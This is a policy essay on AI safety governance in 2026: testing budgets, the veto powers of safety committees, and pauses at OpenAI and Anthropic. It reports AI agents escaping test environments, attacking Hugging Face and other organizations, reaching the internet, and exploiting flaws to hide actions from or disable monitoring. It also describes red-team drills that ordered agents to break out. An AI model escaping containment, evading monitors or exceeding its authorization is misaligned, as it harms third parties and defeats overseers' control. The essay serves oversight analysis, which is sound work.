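Suppose ten of a developer's models have a dangerous fault. A well-funded testing team finds eight of the faults, and a committee halts those eight models. If a manager cuts the testing budget and the team finds only three, the committee halts three and lets seven faulty models through instead of two, although it is just as careful and has the same powers. The manager has let five more faulty models through without having to argue for the release of any of them.

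Reviewers see limited evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that they let outside testers query models more than ordinary customers could, but with a cap that partly depended on technical feasibility. OpenAI had also not trained GPT-5.5 to excel at dangerous tasks, a test that can reveal how much harm a malicious user could do with a model. It said this was appropriate because it keeps the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) private, and that it had run such tests on a model whose weights it released. That may be a sensible use of resources, but anyone reviewing GPT-5.5 had to decide without the results of such a test.

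A committee that can halt releases can also demand better evidence. OpenAI's committee has often done so, according to Kolter's testimony. If managers expect a committee to reject a launch with too few tests, they have a reason to pay for the tests beforehand. Control of the testing budget therefore outweighs the right to halt releases mainly when a committee feels obliged to decide on whatever evidence it is given, or when a launch goes ahead unless the committee objects.

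Research is different because it can take years. If nobody has found a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, delaying a launch for a month won't produce one. The Superalignment team was working on problems of this kind. A committee could refuse every model until somebody solved them, but it would have to hold out for years against investors, customers and staff. Whoever funds the research has much more influence than the committee over whether a solution exists when it is needed.

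Managers can also control evidence without changing the budget. In late 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow that research down, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had seen the evidence, but outsiders could not fully check its conclusions, and more money for testing would not have changed that.

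### Does safety need a protected budget?

Some people in the industry expect safety work to pay for itself, because customers want models that follow instructions and protect their data. A developer with a poor safety record could lose business, face lawsuits or have to stop training while it repairs its systems. On this view, managers already have enough reason to fund safety, and a fixed quota for safety spending might make them fund unproductive research.

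OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's transfer of engineers give this view some support, because both companies put substantial resources into safeguards without any known legal quota. But both acted after serious incidents, so commercial pressure may work best once a failure has become expensive.

Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, according to The Indian Express, and that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. Companies list many unlikely problems in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these statements are weak evidence of how Anthropic sets its budget. Mowshowitz thought the public version played down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. The company may have written what it expected investors to want to hear.

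The commercial argument for safety spending is strongest for security and reliability, because customers notice when they fail. It is much weaker for research on controlling future systems, which may earn nothing for years and mostly benefit people who never buy the product. A protected budget would help that research most. But if the budget were only a percentage, managers could meet it by relabeling product work as safety, so the developer would also need to specify which staff, machine time or tests are protected.

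## Who stopped training and releases in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release. Both companies have a safety framework that sets out who makes such decisions.

### Who decides under the safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. A model with "High" ability needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" ability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

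The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one.

The advisory group has little independence. The chief executive appoints its members and its chair, and he can decide without waiting for its advice. If the group recommends against a release and he approves it anyway, the launch goes ahead under the framework unless the board steps in. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so they might learn that he had ignored it. OpenAI wrote this version of the framework in April 2025, before its restructuring, and the SSC's unpublished contract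 may now require the company to wait for approval.

The chief executive also has the final say over changes to the framework, again subject to the board. Even without changing the framework, OpenAI can loosen its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and publicly announce the adjustment, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company appears not to have published a new version by early December.

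In May OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking it. Not For Private Gain points out that the new framework omits the rule to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, but that framework's promise to halt probably has less legal force than the rules in the newer document.

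Google's February 2025 framework leaves such reviews to councils of its own employees. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether safeguards were good enough.

### How Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Anthropic rolled back that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

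This condition makes a pause least likely when competitors are closest. If Anthropic were training a model it could not properly secure, and a competitor were six weeks from having an equally capable one, the old pledge would have required Anthropic to stop. Version 3.0 would let it continue, because six weeks is hardly a significant lead.

The case for the change is that a pause by a careful company may only let a careless one get ahead. This worry is reasonable when competitors are close behind, but every developer can say the same about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

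Anthropic's board could make this change without the consent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust. If the trust disagreed, it could advise against the change or later replace the directors it had elected. There is no public record of an objection.

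### Who judged that stopping was not required?

OpenAI's staff missed the significance of the agents' messages in May, but had further chances to stop the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, staff traced suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, four days before the attack began.

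It is unclear who received the June advice or whether anyone more senior considered it. The staff who gave it may have been following the rules, because the Preparedness Framework requires a halt only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The framework also mostly covers how to respond to test results, while in this case the danger came from the test itself.

The staff also had incomplete information because the systems that monitor agents' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the models its employees used and on its main training runs, which it considered riskier. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so staff may have come to see them as routine.

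It is still unknown whether the SSC heard about any of this. The committee can't have learned before July 20 that OpenAI's models were behind the attack, because OpenAI itself only worked this out that day, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may produce a fuller record, including what the OpenAI Foundation's directors knew, because the Foundation is also a defendant. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The state wants court orders as well as penalties, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Such an order could restrict OpenAI's testing even if its managers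 disagreed.

In June the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. After the attack, OpenAI changed what staff are expected to do when they are unsure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams when an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing when unsure makes sense when a mistake could do far more harm than a delay.

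OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. These measures give ordinary employees more power to interrupt a dangerous test. But the employees still work for the managers whose projects they interrupt, and OpenAI can change the rule.

### What the two companies stopped

As soon as OpenAI discovered its models' role in the attack, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each project before letting it resume. For its latest models intended for release, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Fortune (2026) described this as OpenAI's first safety pause in development.

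On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and informed the White House. The August stops therefore had two causes, an attack that had already happened and the possibility that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. A blanket halt also interrupts safety experiments, so OpenAI moved those to the new, more secure systems first.

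A second pause began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

At the end of September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In the company's tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, cites the model as an example of the company holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

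In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practices tasks).

Two weeks before that post, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is compatible with the post, since Anthropic paused particular environments rather than all training of a model. Anthropic's stop was therefore narrower than OpenAI's.

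| What stopped | Trigger | Duration | Announced decider | Who allowed it to resume | Reported role of a board, trust or investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | OpenAI; no person or body named | OpenAI; no person or body named | The SSC was to oversee the investigation; no reported role in the pause |
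| OpenAI's largest planned training run | The attack and Astra's possible Critical rating | Until August 28 | OpenAI; no person or body named | OpenAI; no person or body named | None |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days, until October 1 | OpenAI; no person or body named | OpenAI; no person or body named | None |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Planned for October; still held back on November 18 | OpenAI; no person or body named | Not released by November 18 | None specific to this model |
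| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Break-ins by Claude models | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic; no known individual or body | Unclear | None known |

### Who let the work resume?

OpenAI held back its largest training run and others like it because they were meant to produce later versions of Astra, which would probably be even more capable. It restarted the largest run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

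Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it described Astra's safeguards in announcements and judged them sufficient for release. Not For Private Gain calls these safeguards "improvised at the moment of need". OpenAI could answer that the framework requires it to specify safeguards, but not in any particular document.

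Even on OpenAI's reading, its managers wrote the new requirements and decided when they had met them. The SSC could have asked for more, and may have done so privately, but OpenAI has not published any statement from the committee approving the restart. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September, so managers did not restart everything at once.

Outsiders had even less influence over the end of the September pause. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not announce it until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders who thought the fixes inadequate could therefore object only three weeks after training had restarted.

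OpenAI had tested its defenses by ordering teams of AI agents to break out of the research systems. The agents escaped their restrictions, moved between systems and reached the internet. The company says it fixed the flaws they used and found no easy way for agents to have reached the internet without being detected by its monitors.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found other flaws during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers said on October 22 that they had not verified this.

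OpenAI has since made its process more formal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposed requiring companies to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

Who signs off on these reviews remains unclear. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. If "may" means managers choose which decisions to send, they could keep a difficult one from both bodies. If the SSC must approve every move to the next stage, it has a much stronger power than any in the 2025 framework.

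### Did anyone use a formal veto?

No board, trust or investor is publicly known to have ordered any of these stops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the closest to a named decision-maker. According to Axios, he wrote on X that the company had always said it would act if its models' capabilities were outpacing safety.

The SSC may still have had some influence. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May that it had delayed earlier models. Paul Christiano, who openly favors slowing down where necessary, joined the committee 11 days before the September pause and less than three weeks before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. He may have argued for holding the model back, but the timing is weak evidence, because managers would have had good reason to hold it back without him.

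The stops show that managers can halt expensive work quickly when they choose to. In September OpenAI paused its most capable models over an incident it said it had contained. Managers sometimes act before any harm occurs. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of preliminary test results and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it. Still, the broadest pauses came only after a model had escaped its restrictions or attacked someone.

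It is much harder to say what would have happened if managers had wanted to continue, because they stopped before anyone with a formal veto had to overrule them. The clearest known case of staff deciding to continue a dangerous activity is the June evaluation, and no one overruled that decision before the attack. That could be a failure of oversight, or the people who could have intervened may never have heard about it.

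Managers also had commercial reasons to look careful after the attack. Both companies were reportedly preparing to list on the stock market, and Fortune (2026) observed that they seemed to be competing to show the most concern for safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Those incentives helped in August, but they would help less if only a few employees knew about a model's dangers, because a delay would then cost money without improving the company's reputation.

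### Can one company afford to slow down?

The incidents also prompted an open letter from AI companies' staff, "Pacing the Frontier". On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Both treat slowing down alone as too risky for any company, since competitors could take its customers and its lead.

Amodei proposed three steps: letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Altman promised to match that commitment, but researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the program OpenAI announced in November gives evaluators less access than he had promised.

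Anthropic took the same position when it sought money from investors in October. According to Mowshowitz, the company made clear in its prospectus that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. It also warned that it would lose to its competitors if it failed to build AI that improves AI, which gives it a strong reason to continue the research that worries many of its critics most. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for joint action by developers and government measures that change their incentives.

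The claim is too strong for short pauses. OpenAI says securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays", but other research and its work on customer products continued during the August pause. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Anthropic disclosed its own pause less than three months before its stock market listing, and investors were still eager to buy. Meta says it delayed Muse without waiting for its competitors.

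The claim is more convincing for a slowdown lasting years. Anthropic would have to keep paying for computing power it had already ordered while its competitors released better models, and it could spend most of its cash by 2031. OpenAI might also lose researchers to a company still training larger models. A developer that stopped for that long might achieve little if the others continued.

But the argument is also convenient for the executives who make it, because they can call for a slower industry without slowing their own company. They could show that they mean it by committing to a specific limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, that takes effect once named competitors accept it too. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have made such a commitment, though OpenAI has promised to publish concrete proposals for pacing development.

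## What makes a formal safety right hold?

No AI developer's board or trust is publicly known to have forced a stop against management's wishes in 2026, so the industry offers little evidence about when a formal right holds if management resists it. Banks and food companies have a longer history with risk officers, independent boards and legal duties to watch for danger.

### Risk officers at American banks

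*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) tested whether banks with more powerful risk managers lost less. It covered 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007.

The score combines six facts about each bank for each year from 1994 to 2009. Four concern the chief risk officer, who watches for dangers across the whole bank: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Two concern the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

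They measured risk by how far a bank's shares fell, on average, on the worst 5% of trading days each year. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, the fall in the following year was 5.4% to 13.2% smaller, depending on how they controlled for other differences. For a typical bank, that means a fall of about 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

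The risk officers may not have caused the difference. A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, and would then have done well without the officer. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes lasting differences in culture, but a bank might still become more cautious and change both at once. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls around the time of Russia's 1998 financial crisis, and the pattern held. They concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not fully explain the pattern, but that the effect of those changes is hard to separate from the effect of the risk officers.

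Having a risk officer was not enough to protect a bank in the crisis. The share of banks with one rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% in 2008, the worst year of the crisis. Officers' standing varied much more, and even in 2009 fewer than half of the banks counted the risk officer among their five best-paid executives. Neither the officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board committee could reproduce all the results alone. An AI developer that appoints a head of safety without giving that person either rank or a committee with expertise to report to has adopted only a measure that the worst-hit banks also had.

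The banks that suffered most in 1998 did not go on to strengthen their controls more than other banks did. Shareholders also gave managers little encouragement to strengthen controls, since banks with strong controls earned better stock returns during the crisis but not in ordinary years.

The study measured losses to a bank's own shareholders, while an AI model could do most of its harm to other people. The study also didn't record whether a risk officer could forbid a trade. It is therefore decent evidence that rank, pay and an attentive committee help, but it doesn't test the effect of a veto.

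### How Ben & Jerry's lost its independent directors

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement provided for an independent board with authority to protect the brand and its social mission. The independent directors tried to use that authority, but their parent company repeatedly got its way.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Its parent, Unilever, then arranged to sell the local brand rights to an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, who would keep selling it there. Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever to block the deal (Fortune, 2022). A judge refused to block it, and the two sides settled in December 2022. Zinger kept the business.

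A second lawsuit followed in 2024. In its latest version, the independent board accuses Unilever of forcing out the chief executive and the board's chair and blocking political statements, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Unilever says its contract allowed its actions. The company has since spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which now owns Ben & Jerry's.

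By January 2026, six of the board's eight members had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever. A new nine-year term limit, applied retroactively, had removed three of the six, including the chair, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum argues that directors had become ineligible (ConfectioneryNews, *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle*, 2026). The parent company had also stopped paying approved funding to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that joined the lawsuit (McQuiston, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*, 2026).

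On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. He ruled that the independent directors and the charity had no right to sue on the company's behalf (DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026)). The claims about payments and the makeup of the board continue, so the directors may still win something, but they have already been off the board for most of a year.

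The directors had a broad written right and were willing to use it. They lost ground because the parent company could change who sat on the board, withhold money, and dispute in court who was entitled to enforce the agreement. A safety committee is vulnerable to the same tactics unless its founding documents specify who appoints its members, who pays for its work and who can sue.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is better placed in one respect, because it belongs to the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors, whereas Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's. But the committee's approval right rests on a contract between the nonprofit and the company. If the company broke it, the nonprofit would be the obvious party to bring a lawsuit, and nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

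### The duty to monitor central risks

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee their company. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied it to Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker.

In 2015 three people died after an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium, in Blue Bell's products. A shareholder then sued the directors and two executives. According to the complaint, managers had received ten positive tests for listeria in 2014 alone, but the board's minutes for that year don't mention listeria and refer to sanitation only once, when a manager reported that an outside audit had gone well. The directors first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after the first recall. They had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring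 managers to pass on bad results.

The court allowed the suit to continue. Chief Justice Leo Strine wrote that a board must try to create "a reasonable board-level system of monitoring and reporting" for the company's central risks. Following food regulations was not enough, because those rules mostly direct managers' work and don't ensure that directors hear about problems. The case had not reached trial, so the court assumed the shareholder's allegations were true.

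Two years later, a Delaware judge let most of a similar suit against Boeing's directors proceed, after two fatal crashes of one of its airplanes. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021) explains that the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no proper system for reporting on airplane safety and responded poorly to warnings, including press coverage of the crashes. The directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, and their insurers paid.

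OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are also Delaware corporations. A model that breaks out of its test environment is arguably as central a risk to them as listeria is to an ice cream company, so directors who never asked for incident reports could face a similar suit. But the duty only requires directors to make an effort to monitor such risks. Strine cites a suit against General Motors' directors that a court dismissed because the company had a system for reporting risks to the board, even though customers had died. An AI developer's board that has a safety committee and receives regular reports would probably meet this duty, even if the committee approves everything it sees.

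The ruling is stricter about independence. One Blue Bell director owed his career to the family that ran the company, but a lower court had treated him as independent because he once voted against the chief executive on a governance question. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that deciding whether to sue someone strains a relationship far more than an ordinary vote. Likewise, a director who has opposed an AI company's chief executive on a minor matter may still be unwilling to block the release of a flagship model.

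### What the attorneys general can do about OpenAI

California gained several sources of information when it agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's senior managers to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available twice a year. The state also receives the unpublished contract behind the SSC's approval right and any material amendments.

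The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker rights for its special shares or a headquarters outside California. If one of these is a material transaction, the state can hire experts to review it at the nonprofit's expense. That right doesn't cover training runs or releases, so California would have to pay for any experts it hired to examine a model.

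Delaware also receives advance notice of significant governance changes, according to its Department of Justice. Not For Private Gain quotes the state's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, as saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

California's memorandum sets no fines and gives the state no power to halt a model. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. But OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone, and the nonprofit must notify the state before it materially changes the SSC's authority. Directors who wanted to weaken the committee after a veto they disliked would therefore have to explain the change to an official who can sue them.

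So far, California has acted mainly through its general legal powers. It opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued OpenAI on November 16, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue. The reported claims rest on laws against public nuisances and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which apply to companies that never signed a memorandum.

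The suit could produce both a penalty and an order to stop, but California filed it four months after the attack. The state also depends heavily on what OpenAI reveals. In its complaint, the state cites OpenAI's report that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring, and argues that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open enough.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Courts can grant such an order before a trial. If granted, this one would cover development inside the company, where the SSC's power is least clear.

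### Disclosure laws, the White House accord and outside evaluators

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They must also let employees raise safety concerns anonymously, and must share those reports with directors at least quarterly. This gives the board some information that managers have not selected. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At October's pace of revenue, Anthropic would earn that in less than seven minutes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties to publish a framework and report incidents.

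The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly concern models offered in Europe, so they would be much harder to use against an experiment inside a laboratory in San Francisco.

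The leaders of six American technology companies signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary promise of "robust internal controls". The accord calls for an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can find problems that managers missed or hid, but Blue Bell's directors heard good news from an outside audit, which may have reassured them while listeria spread. At Meta and SpaceX, the controlling founder can replace the directors who would sit on such a committee.

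Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer and could learn of a problem while an experiment is still running. These evaluators don't depend on the company for promotion, but they do need it to give them access. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that a company can also limit what evaluators tell the public. Embedded evaluators can't stop anything, so they would be most useful if they reported directly to a body that can, such as the SSC.

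| Outside support | Information | Independence | Penalty | Power to stop | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty to monitor | Encourages boards to demand reports | Courts examine directors' ties | Damages, often insured | None | No known ruling against an AI developer's board |
| California's memorandum with OpenAI | Meetings, notices and contracts | Neither side can end it alone | Only through a court | Only through a court | No known court case to enforce it |
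| California's lawsuit | Subpoena and court evidence | State officials bring the case | Surrender of profits, if the state wins | Court order, if the state wins | Filed in November; undecided |
| California's disclosure law | Frameworks, incident reports and employees' concerns | Protection for whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | None | Frameworks published; no known penalty |
| New York's disclosure law | Frameworks and incident reports | State enforcement | Fines | None | Not yet in force |
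| European Commission | Documents and its own evaluations | Separate from developers | Up to 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, in the European market | No known order to withdraw a leading model |
| White House accord | Audit reports | Depends on who chooses the auditor | None | None | Signed; no known audit |
| Embedded evaluators | Direct view of tests | Partial, since the company controls access | None | None | Began at OpenAI in November |

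### Which changes would strengthen a veto?

A committee needs its own staff to get *timely information*. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to publish specific figures on the money, people and technology it gives the SSC, and to say whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. If the committee tried to stop a training run and the company replied that the committee's powers cover only releases, a committee that shared the company's lawyers would be getting legal advice from the other side of the dispute. Twenty technical specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million, or 2% of the $1 billion the nonprofit has already promised to grant in a year.

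Safety leads could also report directly to the committee, which would have to approve any decision to dismiss them or cut their pay. At Blue Bell, bad test results apparently reached management but not the board, and direct reporting might have changed that. These rules would protect the people who report bad news as well as the directors who act on it. They would not help when staff themselves misjudge the danger, as they did at OpenAI in June, so the committee would also need someone to review the raw incident reports.

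If refusal were the default, managers would gain nothing by submitting evidence late. But the rule's *scope* needs to include large training runs and the first use of a model inside the company, or managers could do the most dangerous work before asking. The rule would also do little good if the committee's members always said yes.

Protected budgets mainly give a committee better information, but a promise to keep paying is weak protection, as the Ben & Jerry's Foundation shows. Money paid in advance into an account that the committee controls would be harder to take back. The equivalent for computing power is a contract for machine time in the committee's own name.

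Publishing vetoes would help a refusal *survive retaliation*. If the SSC announced each formal delay within, say, three months, and any later decision to overturn it, executives could not quietly reverse a delay. Outsiders would also have better evidence of whether the committee was rubber-stamping launches. The committee could leave out details that would help attackers. The main drawback is that managers might share doubts less freely if they expected to read about them later, so the reports should describe decisions without naming the employees who raised concerns.

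Cancellation clauses in computing contracts would make a halt cheaper. Suppose a developer owes $20 billion a year for machines, and its contracts let it stop paying for a quarter of them for up to six months if its safety committee orders a halt. A six-month halt would save it $2.5 billion. If suppliers charged $400 million a year for the clause, it would pay for itself with one six-month halt about every six years. Suppliers may refuse or charge much more, since their own lenders rely on the developer's promise to pay. They would also want an independent committee to decide when the clause applies, because otherwise managers could call a fall in demand a safety halt.

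None of these changes would have protected the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's from the retroactive term limit. A safety committee's members also need fixed terms, removal only for serious misconduct, and a waiting period before anyone can rewrite their mandate. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit could adopt most of these protections itself, but a later majority could repeal them if they rested on a simple resolution. An agreement that cannot be changed without the attorney general's consent would be safer.

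Dedicated staff, refusal by default and protected terms seem the most valuable of these changes. They cost little, and each addresses a different way a committee can fail. Cancellation clauses could save far more money, but a developer's suppliers must agree to them.

### Would a stronger veto do more harm than good?

A committee that must approve everything could slow the response to an emergency, such as attackers finding a way to misuse a model that customers already use. Refusal should therefore be the default only for steps that increase risk, such as training a more capable model or giving more people access. Any responsible employee should be free to pause or repair a system at once. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts already works this way.

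The person with the veto may also come to share the company's interests. Ellul and Yerramilli considered the possibility that banks appoint risk managers without real power just to satisfy regulators. A committee could also block useful models because its members dislike the company or want to avoid all blame. Term limits are a sensible remedy for both problems if everyone knows them in advance and only a few seats change each year. Directors could also be allowed to overrule the committee, for example by a two-thirds vote after 60 days with published reasons. That would prevent a permanent blockade while giving staff, evaluators and attorneys general time to object.

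The hardest objection to a veto that holds is that it could help less careful competitors. The bank study is mildly reassuring, because banks with stronger controls were more profitable on average and their shares did no worse in ordinary years. But banks share the same supervisors, and a bank rarely gains a permanent lead by taking more risk for a year, whereas AI developers fear that a rival could. That fear needn't prevent a delay of a few months, but a committee that wanted to stop work for years would need rules that also bind competitors. Even the European Commission can withdraw models only from the EU market.
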